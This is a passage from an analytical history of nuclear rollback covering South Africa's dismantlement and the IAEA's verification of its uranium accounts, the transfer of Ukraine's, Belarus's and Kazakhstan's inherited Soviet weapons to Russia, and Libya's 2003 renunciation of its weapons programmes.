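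The chapter calls this an assurance problem. A threat can change a government's behaviour only if the government believes that complying will end the punishment. In 1986 the US Congress combined the two disputes in one law, which set five conditions for lifting general sanctions and banned nuclear trade until South Africa joined the NPT. All five concerned political reform, such as freeing political prisoners and starting negotiations on democracy, so disarmament alone would have gained South Africa little. President George H. W. Bush lifted the general sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the treaty, but only after it had met the five conditions.

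Sanctions did influence de Klerk. At a cabinet retreat in December 1989, after a briefing on the damage they were doing to the economy, he said that the country could hold out for another ten or fifteen years but asked whether it wanted to. But he had already approved the dismantling by then. Most plausibly, peace in Angola made the weapons expendable, the coming transfer of power made it urgent to get rid of them, and de Klerk's decision to end apartheid meant that disarming would finally bring some reward. Earlier governments, which intended to keep apartheid, had not disarmed despite fourteen years of pressure.

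South Africa shows that a holder may destroy weapons it has built. But de Klerk's government was about to lose power, so it was largely giving up its successor's future use of the weapons, whereas a government that expects to stay in office gives up its own. The successors did not object, and they have since made disarmament part of the country's diplomacy. In July 2025 the foreign minister reminded a meeting of nuclear exporters that South Africa had dismantled its weapons (Lamola, 2025, *Address by Minister of International Relations and Cooperation*).

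### Rebuilding the history of the uranium

Inspectors could weigh the HEU that South Africa declared, but to check whether it had declared everything, they had to work out how much the pilot plant had made since 1978. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that South Africa first offered the plant's operating records, which the team judged insufficient. The team also obtained accounting records, electricity data from 1980 onwards, and details of imports and transfers. A country has to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

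Inspectors need accurate production records to check that a state has declared all its HEU. Suppose a plant's records show, to within 3%, that it made HEU containing 1,000 kg of U-235. Even if the state truthfully declares 1,000 kg and inspectors weigh exactly that amount, they could not rule out that the plant had made 1,030 kg and that 30 kg was hidden. That is more than the 25 kg of U-235 that the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon, known as a significant quantity. To rule out a missing significant quantity, inspectors would need records accurate to better than 2.5%. The same 3% error would leave only 6 kg in doubt if the plant had made 200 kg, but 3 tonnes, or 120 significant quantities, if it had made 100 tonnes.

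South Africa's real uncertainty was much larger than 3%. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, shows that the trouble lay in the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. The AEC had measured its HEU precisely but paid little attention to this waste, which had almost no commercial value. There were about 370 tonnes of it, containing 0.456% U-235 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. The waste therefore held about 1,690 kg of U-235, more than twice as much as Cochran's estimate for the declared HEU. The standard deviation in that amount was

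370,000 kg × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg of U-235

The AEC put the uncertainty in its HEU production at 526 kg (two standard deviations), or about 21 of the IAEA's "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one weapon. (Cochran's summary gives 256 kg for two standard deviations, but that is closer to one standard deviation.) The AEC said this uncertainty was more than five times the actual discrepancy, from which Cochran inferred that the declared HEU contained between 88 and 105 kg less U-235 than the calculation predicted. That shortfall is about four significant quantities, but it was well within the measurement error, so it was not good evidence of a hidden stock and did not rule one out.

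The inspectors reduced the doubt by examining periods when the plant had shut down or changed its output, which explained much of the discrepancy. They also estimated how much HEU the plant could have made, based on which sections were running and how much uranium the process had lost through chemical reactions. For example, an accident in August 1979 had stopped HEU production for almost two years. To hide extra production, South Africa would have had to falsify thousands of records consistently, including the electricity data. In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that it was reasonable to regard the declared HEU as consistent with both the uranium fed in and the plant's capacity.

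This was a judgement about probability, and the work continued for years. Inspectors still had to open and measure drums of waste whose contents the AEC had only estimated. In 2010 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that analysis of some HEU waste lasted until 2012. South Africa had a small arsenal, one plant that made HEU, unusually complete production records and a cooperative government. Verification would probably be much harder in a country with decades of large-scale production.

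### What the missing records hid

Inspectors could not tell from the uranium accounts what the metal had been for. In 1992, before de Klerk's announcement, an IAEA team visited the test site in the Kalahari and saw a corrugated metal building. The team's hosts said the air force used it as a store and workshop. According to Stumpf, South Africa had put a corrugated iron shed over one of its two test shafts in 1987, and this was probably the same building. The team correctly reported no evidence of a nuclear test there, since South Africa had never carried one out, but its report did not mention the shafts.

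Destroying documents reduced the risk that another country or a thief would obtain the designs, and before March 1993 it also helped the government conceal the programme. The IAEA also wanted the designs kept secret, and its team recommended destroying the remaining drawings, photographs and parts that could reveal the dimensions of a core. The team asked South Africa to keep the archive records for three more months in case questions arose, and then to destroy them.

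But inspectors could no longer check some of what they were told. Armscor had only brief handwritten notes of the parts it removed from the deliverable weapons and no dismantling records for the demonstration device. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because the staff regarded it as ordinary metal. The inspectors could still compare the serial numbers of surviving parts with Armscor's log books for each weapon. They could also trace the HEU through the records of both organisations, so the missing records left larger gaps in the history of the weapons than in the uranium accounts.

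South Africa also refused to discuss the missiles and aircraft that would have carried the weapons, or its foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions. Kelley thinks the inspectors' conclusion was sound despite these limits, but argues that states should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it. The IAEA itself later lost the inspectors' detailed files, which it had kept secret even from its member states. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

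### The uranium and the people who remained

South Africa kept its HEU. Cochran estimated that the pilot plant had made the equivalent of 735 ± 53 kg of 90% enriched uranium for weapons, enough for about 12 Hiroshima-type bombs. The AEC has never published the actual amount. Analysts at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote in about 2011 that hundreds of kilograms from the weapons programme were still in the country, even after the United States had removed some other HEU. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's profile *South Africa*, which runs to 2023, puts the stock at between 100 and 1,000 kg.

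The uranium from South Africa's dismantled weapons is under IAEA inspection, and the country has used it to produce medical isotopes. South Africa was not obliged to give it up, since a state that complies with its inspection agreement may hold weapons-grade uranium. It no longer has an enrichment plant, so it could not easily replace what it uses. A future government that left the NPT could still skip enrichment, the slowest part of the original programme, though it would have to make new cores and weapon bodies. The reversal was therefore fairly shallow, because South Africa scrapped its warheads but kept their uranium.

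The staff also remained. Armscor laid off half the workforce at its new weapons laboratory in 1991, and many of the better-qualified employees rushed to find other jobs. Some of the staff and much of the equipment moved to an ammunition company next door. Kelley thinks that Somchem, an explosives and missile plant near Cape Town, had more of what a future programme would need than the former weapons sites did, including computer codes and people who could model explosions.

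People who lose their jobs in one weapons programme may help another. In 1993 Kelley found that the former weapons factory was making magnets of a size and strength used in uranium centrifuges. He suspects this work may have helped the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology to other countries. The magnets suggest a sale but do not prove one. Also in 1993, South Africa made it a crime for its citizens to help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction.

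Outside observers remained divided for some time. Cirincione (2004), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in April that questions would remain about the weapons complex until South Africa was completely transparent. The IAEA revisited the main sites that year, interviewed staff and checked the equipment again. It found no sign of renewed weapons work and ended its special monitoring.

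### The chemical and biological programmes

South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programmes, and it left outsiders much less to check when it ended them. Heinonen (2016), in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, notes that only the nuclear dismantling was internationally verified. The government ended the chemical programme before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995, two years before that treaty's inspectorate began work. In 1975 it had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, but it developed biological weapons in the 1980s and reportedly used them.

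A foreign scientist had watched South Africa destroy its declared smallpox virus in 1983, but no international team came to confirm that the military programmes had ended. Inspectors could not have repeated their uranium calculation for the biological programme, because one live culture is enough to grow a new stock, as with smallpox virus.

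## Handing weapons over: Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

Unlike South Africa, which dismantled weapons it had built, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited theirs when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. By November 1996 they had handed all of them to Russia, which agreed to dismantle the warheads from Ukraine but kept some of the missiles and bombers. This outcome resembles the consolidation of smallpox virus more than South Africa's disarmament. It is also less clear that the three states ever really held the weapons, because Moscow kept the means to fire them even while they were on the three states' soil.

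### The inheritance and its removal

The Soviet Union left behind about 29,000 nuclear weapons, more than two-thirds of them in Russia. Most of the table's figures for the other three states come from *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022), a history based on archives and interviews in the former Soviet Union and the United States.

| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
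| Long-range missiles | 176 | 104 | 81 |
| Warheads on those missiles | 1,240 | 1,040 | 81 |
| Long-range bombers | 44 | 40 | None |
| Nuclear cruise missiles for the bombers | About 600 | 370 | None |
| Short-range weapons | About 2,600 | Number uncertain | More than 100 |
| Last warheads left | May 1996 | April 1995 | November 1996 |

Warheads are harder to count than missiles and silos. Estimates of the cruise missiles in Ukraine range from 588 to more than 1,000. Confidence that no warhead stayed behind therefore rests largely on Russia's records, though Russia had strong reason to want every warhead back.

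The short-range battlefield weapons left first. They were scattered across nearly every Soviet republic, and officials in Washington feared that some would be stolen or sold. A former Soviet commander told Budjeryn that the military had secretly begun to withdraw them from the Baltics, the Caucasus and Central Asia in the late 1980s. In December 1991 the three states agreed to send the rest to Russia by 1 July 1992. Belarus did so that spring and asked for nothing in return. Ukraine suspended its shipments in early 1992 because, President Leonid Kravchuk said, it had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the weapons. Ukraine resumed shipments in April, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians monitor the dismantling, and finished within weeks.

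The long-range weapons raised a legal problem. In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed START I, a treaty to cut their long-range missiles and bombers. Neither Washington nor Moscow could carry it out without the three new states, which controlled access to the missile bases. But if the three joined a treaty between nuclear powers, they might seem to be nuclear powers themselves. The Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 addressed this by making Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties to START I as successors of the Soviet Union, while committing them to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". START I required only partial cuts, so the United States also insisted that the three leaders promise in letters to eliminate every nuclear weapon on their territory within seven years.

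Belarus's parliament voted to join the NPT in February 1993, and Kazakhstan's did so that December. Ukraine took longer. In September 1993 Kravchuk and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced a deal, but it collapsed at once, partly over whether it covered "all" of Ukraine's warheads. Ukraine wanted to hand over only those it thought START I covered, which left out its 46 newest missiles and their 460 warheads. In November the Rada, Ukraine's parliament, approved START I on the condition that Ukraine had to eliminate only 42% of its long-range warheads, which would have left it with more than 1,000.

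The United States then took a direct part in the talks. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) gives the most detailed account of them, from the viewpoint of a US diplomat who took part. On 14 January 1994 the three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement, under which Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia. Kravchuk promised in a private letter to finish by 1 June 1996. He kept the date out of the published text because many Ukrainians expected the process to take seven years. The last two trains of warheads left on 31 May 1996, a day early.

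Belarus joined the NPT before Ukraine and Kazakhstan but was the last of the three to be free of nuclear weapons. In July 1995 its new president, Alexander Lukashenko, stopped the removal of the last 18 missiles, saying that Belarus and Russia would soon unite and the missiles should stay. Russia's defence minister had to travel to Minsk to settle the matter. Lukashenko wanted to keep Russian missiles in Belarus, not to acquire a Belarusian arsenal.

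### Guarding the weapons and firing them

Ukraine claimed to own the weapons and its soldiers came to guard them, but it could not fire them by itself. In the spring of 1992, many of the missile and bomber troops stationed there began to swear loyalty to Ukraine. By mid-1993, Budjeryn found, such troops guarded the country's four central warhead stores. US officials had assumed that Russians were guarding the bunkers until they learned otherwise in a casual conversation that autumn. Russian officers seemed unworried because they had served with the Ukrainian commanders and trusted them. They had also removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

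Launching a missile depended on Moscow. When the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, resigned, he passed the launch codes to Yeltsin, and the cables carrying orders to the missile bases ran from Moscow. Russia and Ukraine both said that a launch from Ukraine also needed an order from the Ukrainian president. This veto was probably more political than physical. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, a company in Kharkiv that designed missile guidance systems, told Ukrainian leaders that the "blocking button" they wanted could not be added without Russia's agreement.

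Kravchuk did not always know where the weapons were. On a visit to Washington in May 1992, he said about half the short-range weapons had left Ukraine. The next day he said all had gone except those of the Black Sea Fleet, which Russia and Ukraine both claimed. Pifer suggests that either the defence ministry had not told him or the Russians had not told the Ukrainians.

The other two states had even less control. Belarus never contested Moscow's command of the missile divisions and formally transferred them to Russia in July 1992. Stanislav Shushkevich, the speaker of its parliament and a nuclear scientist, told members that "we have nothing to do with these weapons". In Kazakhstan, most officers in the missile and bomber forces were Slavs, and the new state could not rely on their loyalty. It also had no missile industry, so it could hardly have retargeted the missiles, which had been aimed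 at the United States.

### Whether Ukraine could have kept an arsenal

Ukraine was better placed because it had built the SS-24s, the newest missiles on its territory, and had engineers who understood how to guide them. US officials thought Ukraine might become able to launch missiles on its own, although they considered Russia's warnings about this overstated. Estimates of how long this would have taken, often a year or two, are guesses because Ukraine never seriously tried.

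Keeping an arsenal for decades would have been much harder than learning to fire it. Soon after independence, senior officers of the 43rd Rocket Army, which ran the missiles in Ukraine, spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials going through what it would involve. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years, and many would reach the end of it before 2000. They needed regular maintenance, which Russia provided. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, so it could not be sure that ageing warheads would still work. It also had no supply of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts a nuclear explosion. Half of any stock of tritium decays in 12.3 years. The share left after t years is therefore

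0.5^(t / 12.3)

which is about 75% after five years and 57% after ten. The officers and officials judged that the necessary industry would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, at a time when the economy was collapsing.

The missiles were also poorly suited to Ukraine's defence, because they were designed to reach the United States and Ukraine's main worry was Russia. Shaw (2023) points out in *Ukrainian Nuclear Disarmament*, a review of Budjeryn's later book, that the cruise missiles would have been more useful but, unlike the missile factory, had no lobby in Kyiv.

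Hardly anyone in Ukrainian politics openly proposed a permanent nuclear deterrent. An exception was Volodymyr Tolubko, a retired general and member of the Rada, and even he thought a deterrent would work only in close cooperation with Russia. The foreign ministry replied that Russia would demand a military union in return, which most Ukrainian leaders were trying to avoid. Others, such as the environment minister Yuri Kostenko, wanted to keep some missiles for several years as a hedge.

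At a book launch described in VCDNP's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2023), Budjeryn argued that keeping the weapons was a real but risky option. That seems right for the short term, since Ukraine might well have become able to fire some missiles by the mid-1990s. But by about 2000 it would have needed Russian help with the warheads or an industry it did not have.

### Reversal or prevention

None of the three states could fire the weapons alone, and none built the means to do so. Ukraine and Belarus had declared in 1990, before independence, that they intended to be free of nuclear weapons. On one view, the three states therefore gave up an opportunity to become nuclear powers, and removing the weapons prevented proliferation rather than reversing it. Ford gives roughly this reason for not counting them as former nuclear powers, and Budjeryn also calls them cases of "potential nuclear proliferation".

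The argument for calling Ukraine's handover a reversal is that custody matters even without launch codes. Ukrainian troops guarded more than a thousand warheads and manned the launch posts and bombers, and Russia could not have removed the warheads against their will. A government with physical custody has time to work around the locks, or to remove the uranium and use it in its own weapon. If Ukraine had broken up as Yugoslavia did, whoever seized the bunkers would have had nuclear warheads.

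Whether the removals reversed proliferation or prevented it differs by country. In Belarus, Russia moved its own missiles between bases, so the removal was mostly prevention. Ukraine gave up custody of the weapons, which was a reversal, and also gave up the chance to control them independently. Ukraine was still an easier case than South Africa, because it had not paid to develop the warheads and could not maintain them, and Russia wanted them back and could look after them. Few dangerous capabilities have a previous owner that everyone involved will accept as the sole holder.

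The number of holders also fell by more than the number of weapons. Belarus's mobile missiles and Kazakhstan's 40 bombers went to Russia. In the late 1990s Russia acquired bombers and SS-19 missiles from Ukraine, usually by writing off Ukrainian debt. The United States was paying to help return weapons to a country that could still aim them at American cities. Some US officials had preferred to leave weapons in Ukraine as protection against Russia. Secretary of State James Baker thought several nuclear-armed rivals in the region would be worse than one, and his view prevailed.

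### What the three states received

The uranium in the warheads was valuable because it could be diluted to make fuel for power stations. Russia had already agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of weapons uranium in diluted form, and Ukraine wanted its share of the value. In an annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), Russia promised Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and Ukraine promised to send at least 200 warheads in the same period. Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of cash, so the United States advanced it $60 million to start production.

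By then Ukraine had already given up its short-range weapons and had less leverage to demand payment for them. Russia agreed to compensate Ukraine by writing off $400–520 million of Ukraine's energy debt, or around $150,000 to $200,000 per weapon. Yeltsin made the promise in a private letter, because other former republics might otherwise have asked for the same.

Dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers was expensive too. In 1991 Congress created what became known as the Nunn-Lugar programme, after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. In the Trilateral Statement, the United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million from the programme. Ukraine used the money to empty and destroy its silos, the last of them in October 2001, and to cut up many of its bombers. Belarus received an initial commitment of $59 million after it voted to join the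 NPT. The programme removed one practical reason for delay, since none of the three countries could easily have paid for the work.

They also gained diplomatic recognition, which the United States and its NATO allies had made conditional on a promise to disarm. Ukraine also wanted Russia to treat it as an equal successor of the Soviet Union, and according to Pifer the Lisbon Protocol is still the only legal document in which Russia did so. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, asked for American support in joining the United Nations and hoped for investment. He made his written promise to disarm on a visit to Washington in May 1992, where he was also due to sign a deal with the oil company Chevron.

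Ukraine's hardest demand was for protection against Russia. Its diplomats asked for a treaty with security guarantees, but US officials refused, since a treaty would have needed the Senate's consent. Baker would agree only to a document that repeated promises the United States had already made elsewhere. The result was the Budapest Memorandum, formally the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), which Ukraine, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on 5 December 1994. In it the three nuclear powers made six commitments to Ukraine:

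1. to respect "the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine";
2. to "refrain from the threat or use of force" against its territory or political independence, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
3. to refrain from economic coercion that would subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests;
4. to seek "immediate United Nations Security Council action" to help Ukraine if it faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
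5. not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state;
6. to "consult in the event a situation arises which raises a question" about these commitments.

Nobody promised to defend Ukraine. The fourth commitment did not cover an attack with conventional weapons, and Russia could veto any Security Council action. Russia broke the first two commitments when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

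English distinguishes a "guarantee" from a weaker "assurance", but Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both. Before the presidents signed the Trilateral Statement, US officials stated for the negotiating record that this word meant "assurance", and the other two delegations agreed. Ukraine's leaders knew they had obtained only a weak commitment. In the law approving Ukraine's accession to the NPT, the Rada said it would regard the use of force by a nuclear state as "extraordinary circumstances" that jeopardised the country's supreme interests. The NPT allows members to withdraw under conditions described in the same words.

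### Buying uranium from Kazakhstan

Besides its warheads, Kazakhstan inherited a stock of HEU left over from Soviet work on submarine fuel, held at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the north-east of the country. Most accounts put it at about 600 kg, although Budjeryn gives 500 kg. It was enriched to about 90%, so 600 kg contained some 540 kg of U-235, enough for more than 21 weapons by the IAEA's measure. That is not far below Cochran's estimate of all the weapons uranium South Africa made.

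Kazakhstan told the United States about the stock in 1993, and the two governments agreed to remove it secretly in an operation called Project Sapphire. An American team spent several weeks at the plant in the autumn of 1994 packing the uranium into shipping containers. In November, US military aircraft flew it out, and it went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to be diluted later into reactor fuel.

A rough price can be worked out from the US purchase of Russian uranium, which cost about $17 billion for 500 tonnes:

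$17 billion / 500,000 kg = $34,000 per kg

At that rate, 600 kg was worth about $20 million. Kazakhstan reportedly received roughly the same amount in money and aid. The United States paid very little compared with the harm even one weapon could do, and Kazakhstan got a reasonable price for material it had no use for and would have had to guard. Nazarbayev later said that visitors from Iran and some Arab states had shown interest in the country's missiles in early 1992, so other buyers might have appeared for the uranium.

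Buying the uranium also made rebuilding harder, because Kazakhstan had no enrichment plant to replace it. South Africa, by contrast, kept its uranium. However, the method depends on the seller's honesty. The United States could weigh what Kazakhstan offered, but the purchase did not prove that Kazakhstan had no more. It also worked because Kazakhstan wanted good relations with the United States more than it wanted the uranium. A government trying to build a bomb would not have sold it for $20 million.

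### Cost, pressure and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Pifer explains Ukraine's decision mainly by the cost of keeping the weapons and by what the United States and Russia offered and threatened. The arsenal was ageing, and keeping it would have cut Ukraine off from Western aid when it badly needed money. The Ukrainian government seems to have accepted this early. It never published the review by the rocket officers, perhaps to protect its bargaining position. The United States also pressed hard at times. Two days before the presidents were due to sign the Trilateral Statement, Clinton found Kravchuk having second thoughts and told him that backing out risked major damage to relations between their countries.

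Budjeryn accepts that cost and pressure mattered but argues that the NPT did too. The three states had a strong claim to the weapons, because nobody disputed that they could inherit Soviet tanks and aircraft. But the NPT recognises as nuclear powers only states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Kazakhstan pointed out that the Soviet Union had tested weapons on its soil since 1949, and called itself a "temporary" nuclear state. Ukraine said that it owned the warheads but did not possess them in the treaty's sense. Both were trying to fit their claims into a treaty that had no category for them, and foreign governments took the claims as bids for nuclear status. In February 1993 Ukraine's foreign ministry warned that keeping the weapons would make the country a "violator of the international nonproliferation regime". Ukraine's leaders wanted to join Europe and did not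 want other governments to treat their country like Iraq or North Korea.

The three countries' different paths give this argument some support. Pressure explains little about Belarus, where a US negotiator compared getting agreement to "kicking open an open door". Cost explains why Ukraine did not want a permanent arsenal, but not why it had to give up everything within a few years. Some members of the Rada proposed taking 14 years, by which time most of the missiles would have worn out, but Ukraine could not do that and also join the NPT promptly as a non-nuclear state.

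The treaty's influence is harder to separate from that of the states that enforced it. Kazakhstan's reading of the 1967 rule was not absurd, and it failed largely because Baker told Nazarbayev that there was no "third way". In November 1994 the Rada voted to join the NPT while still calling Ukraine the owner of nuclear weapons. Russia rejected the ambiguous wording, which American and British lawyers had been willing to accept. Negotiators solved the problem with a diplomatic note, finished only hours before the Budapest ceremony. The treaty limited what Ukraine could plausibly claim, but the United States, Russia and Britain decided how strictly to apply it. Budjeryn's more modest claim, that without the NPT Ukraine's disarmament might have taken longer and required more American effort, is therefore easier to accept than the idea that the treaty decided the outcome.

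Pifer and Budjeryn both think that Washington's early pressure over the weapons also made them seem more valuable to the Ukrainians who were supposed to give them up. American delegations to Kyiv asked about warheads first, while Ukraine was facing economic collapse. Some politicians concluded that the weapons were the only reason anyone paid attention to Ukraine. Talks went better after the United States offered a broader relationship in 1993, which gave Ukraine some reason to expect help after the warheads had gone. South Africa's earlier governments had expected no such reward for disarming.

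Kostenko has since argued that Ukraine could have obtained a better deal. A review of Budjeryn's book in The Strategy Bridge, a US national security publication, summarises the opposing case. Ukraine was short of time and money, its inexperienced diplomats faced American and Russian negotiators who agreed with each other, and its politicians never settled on an alternative plan.

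## Renunciation: Libya gives up programmes it had not finished

Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced the country's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes on 19 December 2003. Unlike Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which handed over finished nuclear weapons they had inherited, Libya had no nuclear weapons, though it had spent about twenty years trying to buy the means to make one. By early March 2004 its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, had left for the United States. Eliminating the chemical weapons took until 2017, and Gaddafi's government had hidden some of them. Because Libya bought its nuclear equipment rather than learning to make it, the case is a useful test of whether a country can rebuild what it has given up.

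### What Libya had bought

Libya had plenty of uranium, having imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate (yellowcake) from Niger between 1978 and 1981. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004) puts its uranium content at 1,587 tonnes. By the enrichment formula given earlier, with 0.3% U-235 left in the waste, that is enough for about 7.3 tonnes of 90% HEU, or more than 250 of the IAEA's significant quantities.

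But centrifuges work on a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and Libya could not make it. In the 1980s it had bought a uranium conversion plant from a Japanese company. The plant came without assembly instructions, and the equipment for making the gas never arrived. Libya therefore tried to buy the gas from A. Q. Khan's network, which was also selling it centrifuges. It discussed buying 20 tonnes and received about 2. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the gas by weight, so 2 tonnes contain roughly 1,350 kg of uranium, which would yield

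1,350 kg × (0.711 − 0.3) / (90 − 0.3) ≈ 6 kg of 90% HEU

By the IAEA's measure, that is less than a quarter of the amount needed for one weapon. The full 20 tonnes would have been enough for two weapons.

The centrifuge programme was no further along. Khan first offered Libya centrifuges in January 1984, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), but the Libyan official at the meeting thought the technology too demanding for the country. Libya made a deal with Khan around 1990, but UN sanctions disrupted it. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older model and parts for 200 more. Its engineers first ran a single machine successfully in October 2000. They then began building three cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 linked centrifuges, to enrich uranium in stages. The IAEA reports that none was complete when Libya moved the equipment in April 2002,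 while the Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* counts the smallest as fully installed.

By then Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a newer model. Parts arrived in large quantities from December 2002, but without the rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate the uranium isotopes. A year later, inspectors found the parts still in unopened boxes.

In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also supplied papers on how to design and build a weapon. The design resembled a 1960s Chinese warhead and reportedly would not have fitted on Libya's Scud-C missiles. Libya told the IAEA that it had never assessed whether the papers were credible. The agency found this surprising because Libya was spending so much on enrichment, but its inspectors found no sign of weapons work at the workshops, universities and missile plants they visited.

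Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, concludes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that the nuclear programme was failing. Its initiatives collapsed one after another, mainly because the Libyan state was too weak to run them. The programme's last head and Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the ruler's son, both said it had been five years from the nuclear threshold, which she considers clearly unrealistic. Hart and Kile similarly argue in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that Libya's scientists and industry could not absorb what Khan sold them, so the purchases brought the country little closer to a bomb.

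The chemical programme had got further. In 1989 and 1990 a plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, made about 25 tonnes of sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin and can kill if inhaled. Libya's chemists could make nerve agents only in laboratory amounts. American and British experts found no biological weapons programme.

### From the first approach to the announcement

In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Saif al-Islam told British intelligence that his father wanted to discuss these programmes. American, British and Libyan officials met secretly over the following months. In September Gaddafi agreed in principle to let foreign experts visit, but talks on the details made little progress.

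In early October, the American, British, German and Italian governments arranged for the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, to divert to the Italian port of Taranto. Five containers labelled as used machine parts held thousands of centrifuge components, which Khan's network had made in Malaysia. Within days, American officials gave the Libyans photographs of the components and a recording of a telephone call between Khan and the head of their nuclear programme. The first team of experts arrived in Libya on 19 October. During a second visit in December, Libyan officials surprised the team by showing them the weapon designs.

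American, British and Libyan officials settled most of the terms in London on 16 December. The chief American negotiator refused to promise anything specific in return, but said disarming would remove a major obstacle to lifting sanctions. Three days later Libya announced that it had decided to give up the weapons "of its own free will".

The search of the *BBC China* had missed one container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya reported it to the IAEA and sent it out of the country. This is some evidence that Gaddafi meant to end the nuclear programme, though his officials may have assumed the Americans would learn of the container anyway.

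### Shipping the equipment out

Paula DeSutter, an assistant secretary of state who was coordinating the American side of the work, told the US Senate about the first removals (*Testimony of Paula A. DeSutter*, 2004). The work moved quickly in case Gaddafi changed his mind.

| Date in 2004 | Items | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Weapon designs, under IAEA seal | United States, by air |
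| 26 January | About 25 tonnes of cargo, including uranium hexafluoride, centrifuges and guidance sets for five Scud-C missiles | Tennessee, by air |
| January to March | 3,563 empty chemical bombs | Crushed in Libya, mostly with bulldozers |
| March | More than 1,000 tonnes of nuclear equipment, Scud-C missiles, launchers and other items | United States, by sea |
| March | More than 15 kg of unused HEU reactor fuel | Russia |

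*Senate Hearing 108-496* gives the weight of the air cargo. The figures for the ship and the reactor fuel come from DeSutter's later testimony, reproduced in Scoop's *Completion of Verification Work in Libya*. In September 2004 the United States declared its verification essentially complete.

The yellowcake stayed in Libya. According to the IAEA's August 2004 report, workers spent months rearranging the drums, after which inspectors counted all 6,367 of them, tested a random 160 for natural uranium, and weighed and sampled another 23. If 2% of the drums had held something else, a random sample of 160 would have missed them all only about 4% of the time. After civil war broke out in Libya, 2.5 tons of yellowcake went missing and turned up in the south of the country in March 2023, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Libya*.

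Checking that Libya had declared everything was harder than counting what it had declared. In South Africa, inspectors could compare the declared HEU with the output of the plant that made it. Libya had enriched no uranium, so the best evidence of what it owned was what its suppliers had sold it. Members of Khan's network confirmed that they had delivered only 2 of the 20 tonnes of uranium gas. In 2007 they also revealed that Libya had dealt with the network before 1995, which Libya had left out of the four-page history it gave the IAEA in December 2003. When the agency asked about this, Libya disclosed the 1984 meeting with Khan. Former employees of another middleman led inspectors to designs for a plant that could have separated about 10 kg of plutonium a year. The designs were on two boxes of microfiches, and the numbering on the boxes suggested that others were missing.

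The IAEA's 2008 assessment reflects these gaps. It called Libya's account of its nuclear programme as a whole "not inconsistent", which means that the agency had too little information to confirm the account but nothing credible that contradicted it. The agency uses the stronger term, "consistent", when the information fits together and agrees with everything it has found. It had already acknowledged in May 2004 that it was practically impossible to prove whether or not Libya had received any other weapon designs.

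### Why Gaddafi agreed

The Bush administration presented Libya's decision as a result of its own tougher policy on proliferation, including the invasion of Iraq. At a hearing in September 2004, recorded in the House Committee on International Relations' *Disarmament of Libya's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the Democratic congressman Brad Sherman called the link to Iraq an excuse invented after American forces failed to find weapons of mass destruction there. He credited sanctions and the seizure of the centrifuge parts.

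Libyan officials also pointed out that their talks had begun before the invasion, but this proves little because the United States had already been threatening Iraq for months. Libya's offer in the 1990s to discuss its nuclear programme is better evidence against the Iraq explanation. However, Gaddafi seemed to lose interest in the deal during 2003 as the occupation of Iraq ran into trouble, which suggests that fear of an attack did affect how quickly he moved.

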